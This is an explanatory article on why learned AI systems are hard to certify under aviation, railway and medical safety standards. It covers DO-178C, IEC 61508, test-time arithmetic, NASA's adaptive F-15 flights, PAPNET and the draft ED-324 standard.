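# How unsolved assurance problems have slowed or redirected the adoption of AI

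## What must be shown before a machine is certified, and why do learned systems fit badly?

Safety assurance means producing evidence that a machine is acceptably safe for its intended use and explaining how the evidence supports that conclusion. In some industries nobody may sell or operate a machine without it. An airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft until an aviation authority has accepted the manufacturer's evidence, and comparable rules govern railway signalling and many medical devices. Rules for driverless cars vary from place to place. Engineers developed the accepted ways of producing this evidence for machines that people design part by part. A learned system's behaviour comes instead from training on data, and although its makers can measure what it does, they usually cannot explain why any given parameter has its value. People disagree about how far this mismatch has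 slowed or redirected the adoption of AI, and about whether that has been a loss.

### Who has to convince whom

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes assurance as confidence, based on justified beliefs, that a system will work as required and do no harm. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) uses the term for all the activities and documents that together justify accepting the risk. Certification comes after assurance and is an authority's formal acceptance that a product meets the applicable rules.

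The rules for airliners set the required results but leave the methods open. Equipment must do its intended job, and a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must never result from a single fault. A method the authority accepts for showing this is called a *means of compliance*. The usual one for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as one acceptable means and allows others.

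Standards committees write the method for showing compliance. The regulator decides whether to accept that method, and later whether a particular product complies. The developer plans and carries out the activities the method requires, and keeps records that the regulator can ask to see. The FAA applies the same division to AI, so whoever designs a learned component is responsible for its behaviour and must be able to show that it is acceptable. A developer whose technology no standard covers may still apply, but must persuade the regulator to accept the method as well as the product.

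In other industries, developers often meet the same burden with a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the idea grew out of disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A safety case is less prescriptive than DO-178C, which sets a fixed list of objectives. Developers choose their own claims and evidence, and must persuade a sceptical reader that the argument as a whole is sound. This freedom helps developers of learned systems because no single unattainable objective can defeat the argument, but they still have to find evidence for the claims they choose.

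### A warning horn, certified the usual way

Suppose a company wants to fit an airliner with a horn that sounds when the plane descends with its wheels still up. (The example is invented, and simpler than any real one.) Work starts with what could go wrong. The horn might stay silent when the crew needs it, or sound during a normal approach, and safety analysts grade each of these failures by its effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out five grades: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Every grade except the first has a maximum allowed frequency. A major failure, one that significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion.

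Suppose the analysts classify the horn's failure to sound as major. Its software then gets design assurance level C, on a scale from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer has to meet.

Many of those objectives concern how people write and check the software. The FAA explains that engineers used to catch design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and still can for simple systems. For complex systems, either nobody can list every state the system might enter or there would be too many tests to run, so engineers rely on disciplined development to make up for the missing tests.

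The developer next writes a high-level requirement: *the horn shall sound whenever the aircraft is below 800 feet and the wheels are not down*. Low-level requirements turn this into terms that a programmer can implement directly, such as which sensor supplies the height and what to do when a reading is missing. Then comes the code:

```
if height < 800 and not wheels_down:
    horn = ON
else:
    horn = OFF
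```

Testers base their tests on the requirement rather than the code. They check that the horn sounds at 700 feet with the wheels up, and that it stays silent at 700 feet with the wheels down and at 900 feet with the wheels up. Traceability is the documented link between requirements, code and tests. It lets a reviewer start at any line of code and find the requirement it serves, or start at a requirement and find its code and tests. A line that serves no requirement should not be in the program.

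The last step is structural coverage, in which a tool records which parts of the code ran during the tests. Suppose a programmer added a line to silence the horn when the flaps are up, then forgot about it. None of the three tests raises the flaps, so the coverage report shows that the line never ran, and somebody has to account for it. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), the purpose is to find such unexecuted code, because it can point to a function nobody intended or to a gap in the requirements or tests. At the strictest level, the developer must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The three tests above happen to do that for height and wheels.

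### The same steps with a trained network

Suppose the horn now has to warn of a vehicle on the runway, and a camera and a neural network detect the vehicle. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers in the chain, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of images.

Most of the hazard analysis still applies to learned systems, because a missed truck is equally dangerous whatever missed it. The FAA expects the existing method of assigning levels to serve as a starting point. The exception is the step in which analysts list the ways a component can fail. The FAA warns that a network's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable at all.

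The high-level requirement is still easy to write: *the horn shall sound when a vehicle is on the runway within 1,500 metres*. The requirements one level down would have to define which arrangements of pixel values show a vehicle. The company is training a model because nobody can write that definition.

According to the FAA, a designer in ordinary engineering derives each lower requirement from the one above it and justifies the step by rational explanation and traceability, but with a learned component "those links are broken". The lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm itself, so the designer can neither derive them from the level above nor show that they cover it. Reviewers can trace the code back to the definition of the network, but no further. If a weight in the network has the value 0.37, for example, no requirement calls for that value, and nobody could say what would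 go wrong if it were 0.36.

Training data is a partial specification for a learned system. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes labelled data as correct examples of the function that training is supposed to infer. These examples fix the right answer only for the images in the data, so two networks could agree on every training image and disagree about a grey truck in fog without either breaching anything the developer had written down. Agogino and colleagues therefore want evidence that the data is representative, relevant, complete and accurate. Completeness can only be judged against a description of the conditions in which the system has to work (its operational design domain), so someone has to write that description and include fog in it. Written requirements have gaps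 too, but a reviewer who reads "below 800 feet" knows how the requirement applies at every height, and nobody can work out a general rule like that from ten thousand labelled photographs.

Structural coverage fails because it becomes too easy to achieve. A network's code is a handful of loops that run in much the same way for every image, while its behaviour lies in the weights. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier result in which one randomly picked input was enough to execute all of the code. The developer can therefore meet the objective and learn almost nothing. If training had produced a network that misses yellow vehicles, the equivalent of the forgotten line about the flaps, the fault would be in the weights, which coverage tools do not examine. The FAA describes this problem as assuring "innocuity", roughly the absence of harm from anything the system does beyond its intended function,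 and names it as the largest challenge for AI.

A developer might try to treat the weights as configuration data, like a navigation database. DO-178C has a provision for such files, but whoever uses it must verify all the behaviour that the file's contents produce, and Dmitriev and colleagues judge that impossible for a large network. They do find that a network can meet the standard at level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, because it can stand in for those requirements and satisfy the remaining objectives. This is an analysis of the standard and not a certified product, and it would not cover the horn, which is at level C. Networks run into trouble once developers must account for the inside of the software. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported that EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body,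 had jointly found the existing standards inadequate for AI in safety-critical systems and had called for new means of compliance.

### Why not test for longer?

For modest targets, a long enough record of correct warnings can reasonably count as proof, whatever happens inside the network. How long the record must be takes only a few lines to calculate.

Assume that failures arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without any failure is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. Suppose the test does end without a failure. To rule out a rate as bad as λ with 95 per cent confidence, the test must have been so long that a system that bad would have got through it at most one time in twenty:

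$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours, T comes to about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Applied to the FAA's ceilings, the rule gives these figures:

| Worst effect of failure | Software level | Ceiling per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | With 100 copies running day and night |
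|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

The strictest ceiling on failure rates is less extreme than it can seem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and an aircraft contains many critical systems.

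The rule's assumptions all make testing look easier than it is. The failure rate must stay constant, and nobody may alter the software during the test. The test conditions must match those of real service, which for a camera includes the right share of fog, glare and snow. Somebody must also notice every failure. A camera taking ten frames a second for 3 billion hours would produce about 10¹⁴ images, and each would need a trustworthy answer to compare with the network's.

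In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. They found that the expected wait for a single failure would be about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

Fixing faults as they are found does not solve the problem either, because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first and leave those that rarely cause one. In failure data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the time spent on test was 22 times the achieved mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running.

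Letting several versions of a program vote would make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate if the versions failed independently, but experimental evidence suggests they don't. Three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours are easy enough to test individually, and if their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same images seem at least as likely to make the same mistakes.

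Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion at all. After $t_0$ hours without failure, their formula puts the chance of surviving another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

which is one half when $t$ equals $t_0$. A billion perfect hours buy even odds of a second billion. Anyone who wants to claim more has to bring in confidence from elsewhere. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours must more or less begin by believing in a median time to failure of a million hours in order to end up believing in it.

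This argument applies to conventional software too. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the 10⁻⁹ requirement for civil aircraft excluded software faults, and they doubted that a good development process could supply the missing confidence. If a method has succeeded in ten projects out of ten, and we again assume no prior knowledge, the expected chance that it succeeds in the eleventh is only 11 in 12. Defenders of neural networks can fairly object that nobody ever demonstrated a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for ordinary flight software.

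The complaint is partly right. Nobody would have shown by measurement that the horn's code fails no more than once in a billion hours. But people can read that code, debate each line and find the one that deals with the flaps. This kind of evidence is hard to turn into a probability, but it applies to situations that no test included. The developer of a neural network has much less of it, so the case for certification depends more on testing, which cannot provide enough evidence at levels A and B.

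### Learned and learning systems

Everything so far concerns *learned* systems, whose training ends before use. The FAA treats *learning* systems, which keep changing in service, separately. A regulator can assess a learned system much like any other design, once at the start and again for every update. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The agency mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possibilities, perhaps under new regulations. In 2024 it gave the problem low priority and expected it to remain a research topic for more than three years.

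The testing arithmetic supports the same conclusion, since failure-free hours count only towards the version that ran them. A learned system that its maker retrains every month has a milder form of the same problem, because each release needs fresh assurance and the cost limits how often the maker can improve the product.

### Delay, restriction and redirection

When the evidence falls short, a learned system is usually delayed, restricted or redirected rather than abandoned. *Delay* means that it enters its intended use later than it would have if an accepted way of assuring it had existed. *Restriction* means that it enters use on narrower terms, for instance in a less critical function, in tighter operating conditions or with a person confirming each output. *Redirection* means that the developers replace the network with something easier to certify, or offer the system to users who need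 no such approval. The company with the runway camera might wait for a new standard, settle for an advisory light at level D, or sell the camera to airport ground crews.

Restriction can also be a step toward fuller use. The FAA encourages companies to begin with low-risk functions, experimental aircraft and small drones, so that the regulator and the companies gain experience before anyone attempts a critical system.

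Delay is the hardest outcome to establish because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. After a series of meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024, the FAA wrote that uncertainty over acceptable methods was a barrier to market adoption. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, blame safety concerns for the lack of widespread adoption in commercial aviation, and add that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in entertainment systems. Safety concerns do not easily explain the absence from entertainment systems, because FAA guidance requires the maker of a seat-back screen to show little more than that the screen cannot disturb other equipment or endanger anyone on board. If AI was missing there too, something besides assurance was holding it back, perhaps cost, slow refits or the lack of a strong reason to want it.

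## What did certifiers decide when they first met neural networks?

Research on AI for the cockpit is older than most of the aircraft now flying. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Error Prevention* (Chien, Brew and colleagues, 1980), an FAA-funded report from the University of Illinois, described a demonstration system for monitoring an aircraft and diagnosing its faults. Three years later, the engineers Klos, Edwards and Davis called for an "electronic crew member" to simplify cockpits. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues) traces the idea's later history.

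The AI of that period consisted mainly of expert systems, collections of if-then rules that specialists supply and programmers write down. With one such rule, the computer might advise shutting down an engine when its oil pressure is low and its temperature is rising. Klos and colleagues did not think certification would be a major obstacle, because avionics already contained many of the algorithms they needed.

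By 1993 others had test-flown some of this technology. Harrison, Saunders and Saraceni (1993) reviewed it in *Artificial intelligence and expert systems for avionics*, a paper based on a technical report for the FAA. According to Schweiger and colleagues' summary of the paper, the systems performed very well and behaved deterministically, but they had too many possible inputs to test and lacked qualified tools and some of the documents that should come between requirements and code. Engineers could work on all of these problems, and the paper concluded that deterministic, knowledge-based systems could in general meet DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. But it also concluded that systems with a "learning capability" would probably not find a place on civil aircraft.

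EPSF, the French railway safety authority, explained the reason for this split much later, in *Artificial intelligence* (2023). It said that if people write a complete set of rules and code them correctly, the result will be what they expect, whereas with a learned system somebody also has to show that the learning went well. Rule-based systems did reach airliners. Schweiger and colleagues give the example of the Airbus A320, whose displays of aircraft systems change to suit the situation.

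The 1993 verdict was a forecast by researchers, not a ruling on an application. Its term "learning capability" clearly covers a system that keeps changing in flight, but it is less clear whether the term was meant to include a network that its makers train on the ground and then freeze.

### NASA's F-15

NASA flew both kinds. Its Intelligent Flight Control System project used a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. In such an aircraft, a computer turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers choose the settings that determine how strongly each surface responds, and they work these out for an intact aircraft. If part of the tail jams or a wing loses its tip, the settings are wrong, and nobody can prepare a corrected set for every kind of damage. NASA wanted a neural network to make the correction in flight.

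The pre-trained network learned from data on the undamaged aircraft before take-off, and its weights then stayed fixed. It gave the controller estimates of how the aircraft should respond. The adaptive network kept learning during the flight. In the project's first generation, according to NASA, this network mapped the aerodynamic changes caused by a simulated failure and passed these to the flight control system. In later flights it acted on the controller more directly, using the aircraft's measured response to change the control settings as the pilot flew.

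In 2006, for the first time, NASA let this network learn in real time with failures present. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a series of flights in which the computer behaved as if one stabilator (a movable half of the tailplane) had frozen in place. Pilots then tried to fly in formation with the network on and with it off. The network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but with it on the aircraft also tended to oscillate in roll, as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements reinforced each other. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, by Bosworth, reports a second set of tests, in which engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. A follow-on project tried to improve the network. *Flight Test Comparison of Different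 Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, says the earlier flights had shown a potential for better performance.

That is a fair description of a research result, but it falls well short of what a certifier would need. The roll oscillation is an example of the problem the FAA now calls innocuity. The network did roughly what its designers wanted in pitch but also produced unwanted behavior in roll, which became apparent only in a flight with a pilot on board.

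Several safeguards made the flights acceptable. The team ran the software on a ground test bench first, then flew only within a limited range of speeds and altitudes. The failures were simulated, so the aircraft itself was sound. A presentation by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, distinguishes Boeing's primary flight control software, the "conventional mode", from the "enhanced mode", which contained the research software. The network ran on a research processor that had no duplicate, but if the network went wrong, the pilot could return to the conventional mode and land. An airliner whose tail has really jammed lacks this fallback, because the conventional settings no longer work.

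The system stayed experimental partly because nobody had set out to certify it. The goals in Bosworth's presentation are to demonstrate new control methods and advance the technology for future designs. Clearing one research aircraft for a series of flights also requires far less than certifying a design for airlines. But a manufacturer that wanted to certify such a system would have found no accepted method. Schweiger and colleagues judge that a network that learns in flight is incompatible with the certification rules unless a monitor can keep it safe, because its behaviour depends on future conditions. About ten years after the 2006 flights, the FAA published a two-phase study, by NASA and then Honeywell, of what software assurance for adaptive systems would require under DO-178B and DO-178C.

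### What "not recommended" means

Outside aviation, the best-known early judgment on AI appears in one row of a table in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Several industries base their own standards on it. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Its software part, IEC (1998), came out in December 1998 and includes tables that give a recommendation for each technique at every level.

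The row is in the software architecture table. In IEC (1997), a version dated a year before publication, it reads "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The committee made no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marked it NR ("positively not recommended") at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses an NR technique anyway should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

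So the entry covers only fault correction, and even there it is not a prohibition. A companion volume, IEC (2000), describes the AI-based systems the committee had in mind, which forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance and supervision while the equipment runs. The description is about rules, which "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these", and one of its two references is a 1989 textbook on expert systems. It does not mention training or neural networks. The next row, on systems that reorganise themselves after a failure, has identical marks, so the committee seems to have worried about software that repairs itself in service.

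Other entries show how loosely an NR binds:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, fault correction | no view | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | no view | NR | NR | NR |
| Safety bag | no view | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| The C programming language, unrestricted | recommended | no view | NR | NR |
| C with a restricted subset, coding standard and analysis tools | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

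Engineers write safety software in C under IEC 61508 by adopting the restrictions in the last row, so people don't describe the standard as a ban on C. The safety bag, an early form of runtime monitor, is a separate computer that monitors the main one and stops it from doing anything dangerous. For further reading on the safety bag, the IEC volume cites a conference paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*, so the committee was not hostile to everything labelled AI.

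Later readers dropped the words "fault correction" from the guidance. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing about autonomous railways, say the guidance is that AI is "positively not recommended" above SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices that cites the 2010 edition, also omits the words.

EN 50128, the European railway software standard, had a row with the same title and was a little stricter, marking AI fault correction as not recommended from SIL 1 upwards. The broad reading has since become more accurate in railways, because a draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, to EN 50128's successor, CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), titles the row "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".

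The misreading probably discouraged some engineers from trying, although nobody has measured this. Deleting the row would not have allowed a neural network to pass, because it still could not have met the standard's ordinary clauses. The IEC standard requires tests showing that each software module performs its intended function and no unintended ones. Source code has to be readable and understandable. Where data configures the software, somebody must verify "correctness of the data values", which nobody can do for a network's weights.

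The IEC standard did leave developers one option, which was to rely on a component's record in service. This is allowed if the component's specification has not changed, it has run for at least a year in different applications, and it has had no safety-related failure. The amount of experience needed follows the same logarithmic rule as the test times for aircraft software. Showing with 99.9 per cent confidence that lesser failures occur less than once in 100,000 demands takes 690,000 runs. A trained network could in principle accumulate such a record, but it would need permission to operate first, and IEC expected this evidence to be enough by itself only in rare cases.

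### Networks that were already at work

While the standards committees were advising caution, companies were selling neural networks for safety-related jobs. The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, commissioned a survey from the statistician Paulo Lisboa. His report, *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001), found products on the market and some in routine use, including systems for cancer screening and for detecting fires in office blocks. US regulators had cleared some of the medical systems. Lisboa expected the technology to improve safety.

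Two years later, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly of the University of York were less optimistic in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003). They wrote that no analytical methods existed for certifying a network, and that networks in safety-critical work were therefore usually limited to giving advice. They proposed four criteria that a safety case would have to support. The network's mapping from inputs to outputs must be safe, its behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, it must tolerate faulty inputs, and it must never produce a hazardous output.

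Repeatability is easy for a network whose weights are frozen, since the same image always gives the same answer. The first and last criteria are much harder because they have to hold for every input, including those no one has thought of. In later work on jet engine control, Kurd and Kelly turned to a kind of network whose contents engineers can read as approximate if-then rules, and limited how far training could change those rules. These restrictions made it possible to apply the argument that had favoured expert systems in 1993 to a network that learns, but they removed most of the freedom that makes networks useful for images.

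In November 1995, three years before the IEC published its table, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cancer-screening system in which neural networks selected images for a person to judge. The system, PAPNET, was made by the American company Neuromedical Systems and rechecked cervical smears that a laboratory had already passed as negative. A smear contains a great many cells, of which only a few may be abnormal, and people examining slides under a microscope miss some of the abnormal ones. PAPNET scanned each smear, and its neural networks picked out the 128 images most likely to show something wrong. A trained person looked at these on a screen and decided whether the slide should go back under the microscope.

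PAPNET could be approved because its job limited the harm its errors could do. If it missed an abnormal cell, the patient kept the negative result that the laboratory had already given her. If it picked out a harmless cell, a reviewer spent a few seconds dismissing it. It could not overturn a positive finding, and the reviewer could judge each image without knowing anything about the network's weights. The one indirect risk was that laboratories would read slides less carefully the first time because they expected PAPNET to catch their mistakes.

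The evidence was also practical to collect. An aircraft maker has to show that a failure almost never happens, but the makers of PAPNET had to show that it found a useful share of the abnormal smears that people had missed. If the true share were about 80 per cent, a trial with 400 such smears would measure it to within about four percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Collecting 400 missed cancers and precancers is slow, since laboratories have to search their archives for them, but it takes far less time than the 30 million failure-free hours for level B software.

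PAPNET failed commercially despite FDA approval. PAPNET added a second reading, and a second bill, to a test valued mainly for being cheap, and too few laboratories bought the service. Neuromedical Systems filed for bankruptcy in 1999, more than three years after the FDA accepted the evidence for PAPNET, and a competitor, AutoCyte, bought its intellectual property.

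## Why have neural networks taken so long to reach the certified cockpit?

Companies that wanted to put a neural network in a cockpit had no route to approval comparable to PAPNET's. By the late 2010s, networks could find aircraft and runways in camera images well enough to interest avionics makers, but DO-178C gave them no way to account for a network's internal workings in software more critical than level D. Industry and regulators began work on a new means of compliance in 2019. In late October 2026, the main standard was still a draft, and the best-known applicant had been waiting for almost five years.

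### The W-shaped process

Much of the groundwork came from two joint projects between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for pilots. The first ended in March 2020 with a report that used landing guidance as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which finished in May 2021 and dealt with a network that detects other aircraft.

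Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Down the left side, they break requirements into smaller ones until they reach code. Up the right side, they test each piece against the requirement at the same level. With a learned component, nobody can complete the last steps from requirements to code. The two projects therefore added a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

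The runway camera's developers, in the example from the first section, begin with requirements, which now cover the data as well as the system. The data requirements specify which vehicles the images must show, at what distances, in what weather and at which airports. The developers then collect and label images to match, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.

Before training starts, the developers decide how to measure performance, which network designs to try, how to choose between them, and what software and hardware to train on. They then fit a network to the training images, check it on the validation images, adjust the design, and repeat until they have a best candidate.

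Then they verify the trained model by running only that candidate on the test images, which they have not used before. The results estimate how well it will do on new images and give the safety analysts a list of failures. Cima and colleagues warn that anyone who compares several models on the test set must control this carefully. A developer who keeps the model with the best test score is in effect training on the test set.

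The network now has to move from the powerful computers used for training to a small one on the aircraft. Developers convert it and often store its weights with fewer digits, and either step can change its answers. They therefore verify it again on the target hardware, checking speed and memory as they would for any software, and also whether it is still accurate. An independent reviewer then confirms that the data met its requirements and that the developers used the data properly throughout. After that, ordinary system testing resumes.

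The W gives reviewers a training process to inspect where DO-178C left a gap. If the system misses yellow trucks, an investigator can work back through the training run to the data and may find that it contained hardly any. But no step explains an individual weight, and a careful training process can still produce a network with a fault that nobody thought to test for. Confidence that the network will handle images outside the data rests mostly on tests of the trained model and on whatever mathematics can extend their results.

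### What a generalisation bound can show

In its guidance, EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalization bounds", according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American policy by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee, at a stated confidence, that a model's error rate on new data will not exceed its measured error rate by more than a stated margin.

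The simplest one is Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a finished network gets a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ test images wrong, and those images are independent samples of the conditions it will meet in service. The chance of getting so flattering a result when the true error rate $p$ is worse by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ is then limited:

$$P(p > \hat{p} + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

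For 95 per cent confidence and a margin of one percentage point, $n$ is $\ln 20 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or about 15,000 images, which a company can collect.

The calculation works only if the developers chose the network without looking at the test images. A bound taken from the training images has to allow for every network that training might have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each could take any of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and covering them all by the same method requires

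$$n \approx \frac{32{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{11}$$

or about 110 billion images. Theorists have much sharper methods than this, but guarantees derived from training data still tend to be too loose for a certifier to use. In practice the untouched test set does most of the work.

Even a good bound is limited as evidence for certification because it describes only average error. If one image in a thousand shows fog, failing on every foggy image adds only a tenth of a percentage point to a network's error rate, but the network will still fail when a crew lands in fog. The bound also holds only if conditions in service match the test data. Cima and colleagues call this an essential prerequisite, so they also studied monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

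Another difficulty is that the bound is on errors per image, while aviation rules count failures per flight hour. At ten images a second, an error rate of 1 per cent means 360 wrong images an hour. Tracking software can smooth over most isolated errors, but successive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses a truck in one will probably miss it in the next. Engineers must model that dependence to convert the per-image error rate into a failure rate per flight hour. Generalisation bounds are therefore useful for claims of about one error in a hundred or a thousand, but for much rarer errors they run into the same sample-size problem as testing.

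### Reading runway signs at level D

One research group has tried to take a neural network through the existing standard, DO-178C. Its members had already argued on paper that a network could satisfy the standard at level D. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a network they then built to find and classify the signs beside runways and taxiways, and considers three uses for it. Reading signs aloud to a pilot would be level D, since the pilot can still see them. Braking automatically when the aircraft passes a "do not enter" sign would be level C. Guiding an aircraft with no pilot would be level B or A.

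The researchers found no public collection of airport sign images, so they made one with a flight simulator. They kept 500 labelled images from four American airports and set aside 30 per cent for testing. They added about 50 real images, mostly taken from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to achieve an average precision above 95 per cent, and it exceeded 99 per cent on the combined test images.

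Level D was within reach because the standard did not require the group to explain the network's weights at that level. The group listed eleven development and verification objectives, all concerning high-level requirements, the overall architecture, and whether the finished program meets those requirements. They treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements and had colleagues review them alongside the written ones. They sorted the test images into folders by requirement, so that a reviewer could see that each requirement had tests, including tests in poor light and with objects that carry text but are not signs. They left some objectives, such as compatibility with the aircraft's computer, out of the study because they judged them no harder to meet for a network than for other software.

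The evidence about performance is thin, though. A perfect score on 50 independent images shows, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 6 per cent, and the required maximum was 5 per cent. A real applicant would need far more data, but Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept, not test exhaustively. They also used failures on the test images to decide what to fix, and enlarged the data until the test score was high enough. Reusing test images in this way weakens a generalisation bound.

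### Two networks for level C

At level C the developer must also produce low-level requirements, trace them and measure structural coverage. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues dealt with this by changing the system around the network. They added a second network that does the same job and a simple monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or place it in sufficiently different parts of the image, the monitor marks the output as invalid.

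The argument depends on the networks failing at different times, so the group made them as different as it could. The first examines an image in one pass, while the second proposes likely locations and then inspects each one. Different people built them, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A dangerous output now requires both networks to make the same mistake, so the group argued that each could stay at level D while the whole system qualified for level C.

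They then went through 23 objectives that level C adds or that needed fresh treatment. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code. For the remaining five, which include traceability and structural coverage, they relied on the architecture. They argued that a system with two networks and a monitor can tolerate the problems that make networks hard to certify, though they did not solve those problems.

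Whether it can depends on how often the networks fail together, which the study did not measure. If each network errs on one image in 100, and the errors are independent, both err on one image in 10,000. If the second network also errs on a tenth of the images the first gets wrong, both err on one in 1,000. Some overlap can be expected because one camera feeds both networks, and glare on the lens would affect them equally. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs also suggests that the errors would overlap. The group also chose the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, rather than by analysing how much disagreement would be dangerous.

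A regulator might not accept the step down to level D either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not let a learned component be assigned a lower level simply because it is part of a larger system. Dmitriev's group could reply that their case rests on redundancy, an established argument in aviation, but they would have to persuade the regulator that it applies to neural networks.

The same method does not extend to levels B and A. Under the usual rules for aircraft systems, two independent components can each be assured to one level below the function they perform together. A level B function would therefore need two level C networks, but a single network has only reached level D, and a developer cannot apply the one-level reduction twice. Invalidating the output when the networks' results conflict is also safe only if a pilot is looking out of the window. An aircraft that steers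 itself by the signs would still need a valid position.

### Waiting for the standard

SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee on AI in 2019. In April 2021 they published its statement of concerns, in which the committee found existing standards inadequate. The committee then began drafting a standard that follows the W-shaped process and will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

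Progress has been slow, partly because the committee works by consensus among manufacturers, regulators and academics. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, records that the first SAE ballot closed in April with about 1,800 comments to answer. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A companion report on use cases had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

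The first edition will help only some applicants. It covers only networks that are trained by supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and that stay fixed in service. It goes no higher than level C because the committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B, so it will do little for a company that wants a network to land an airliner.

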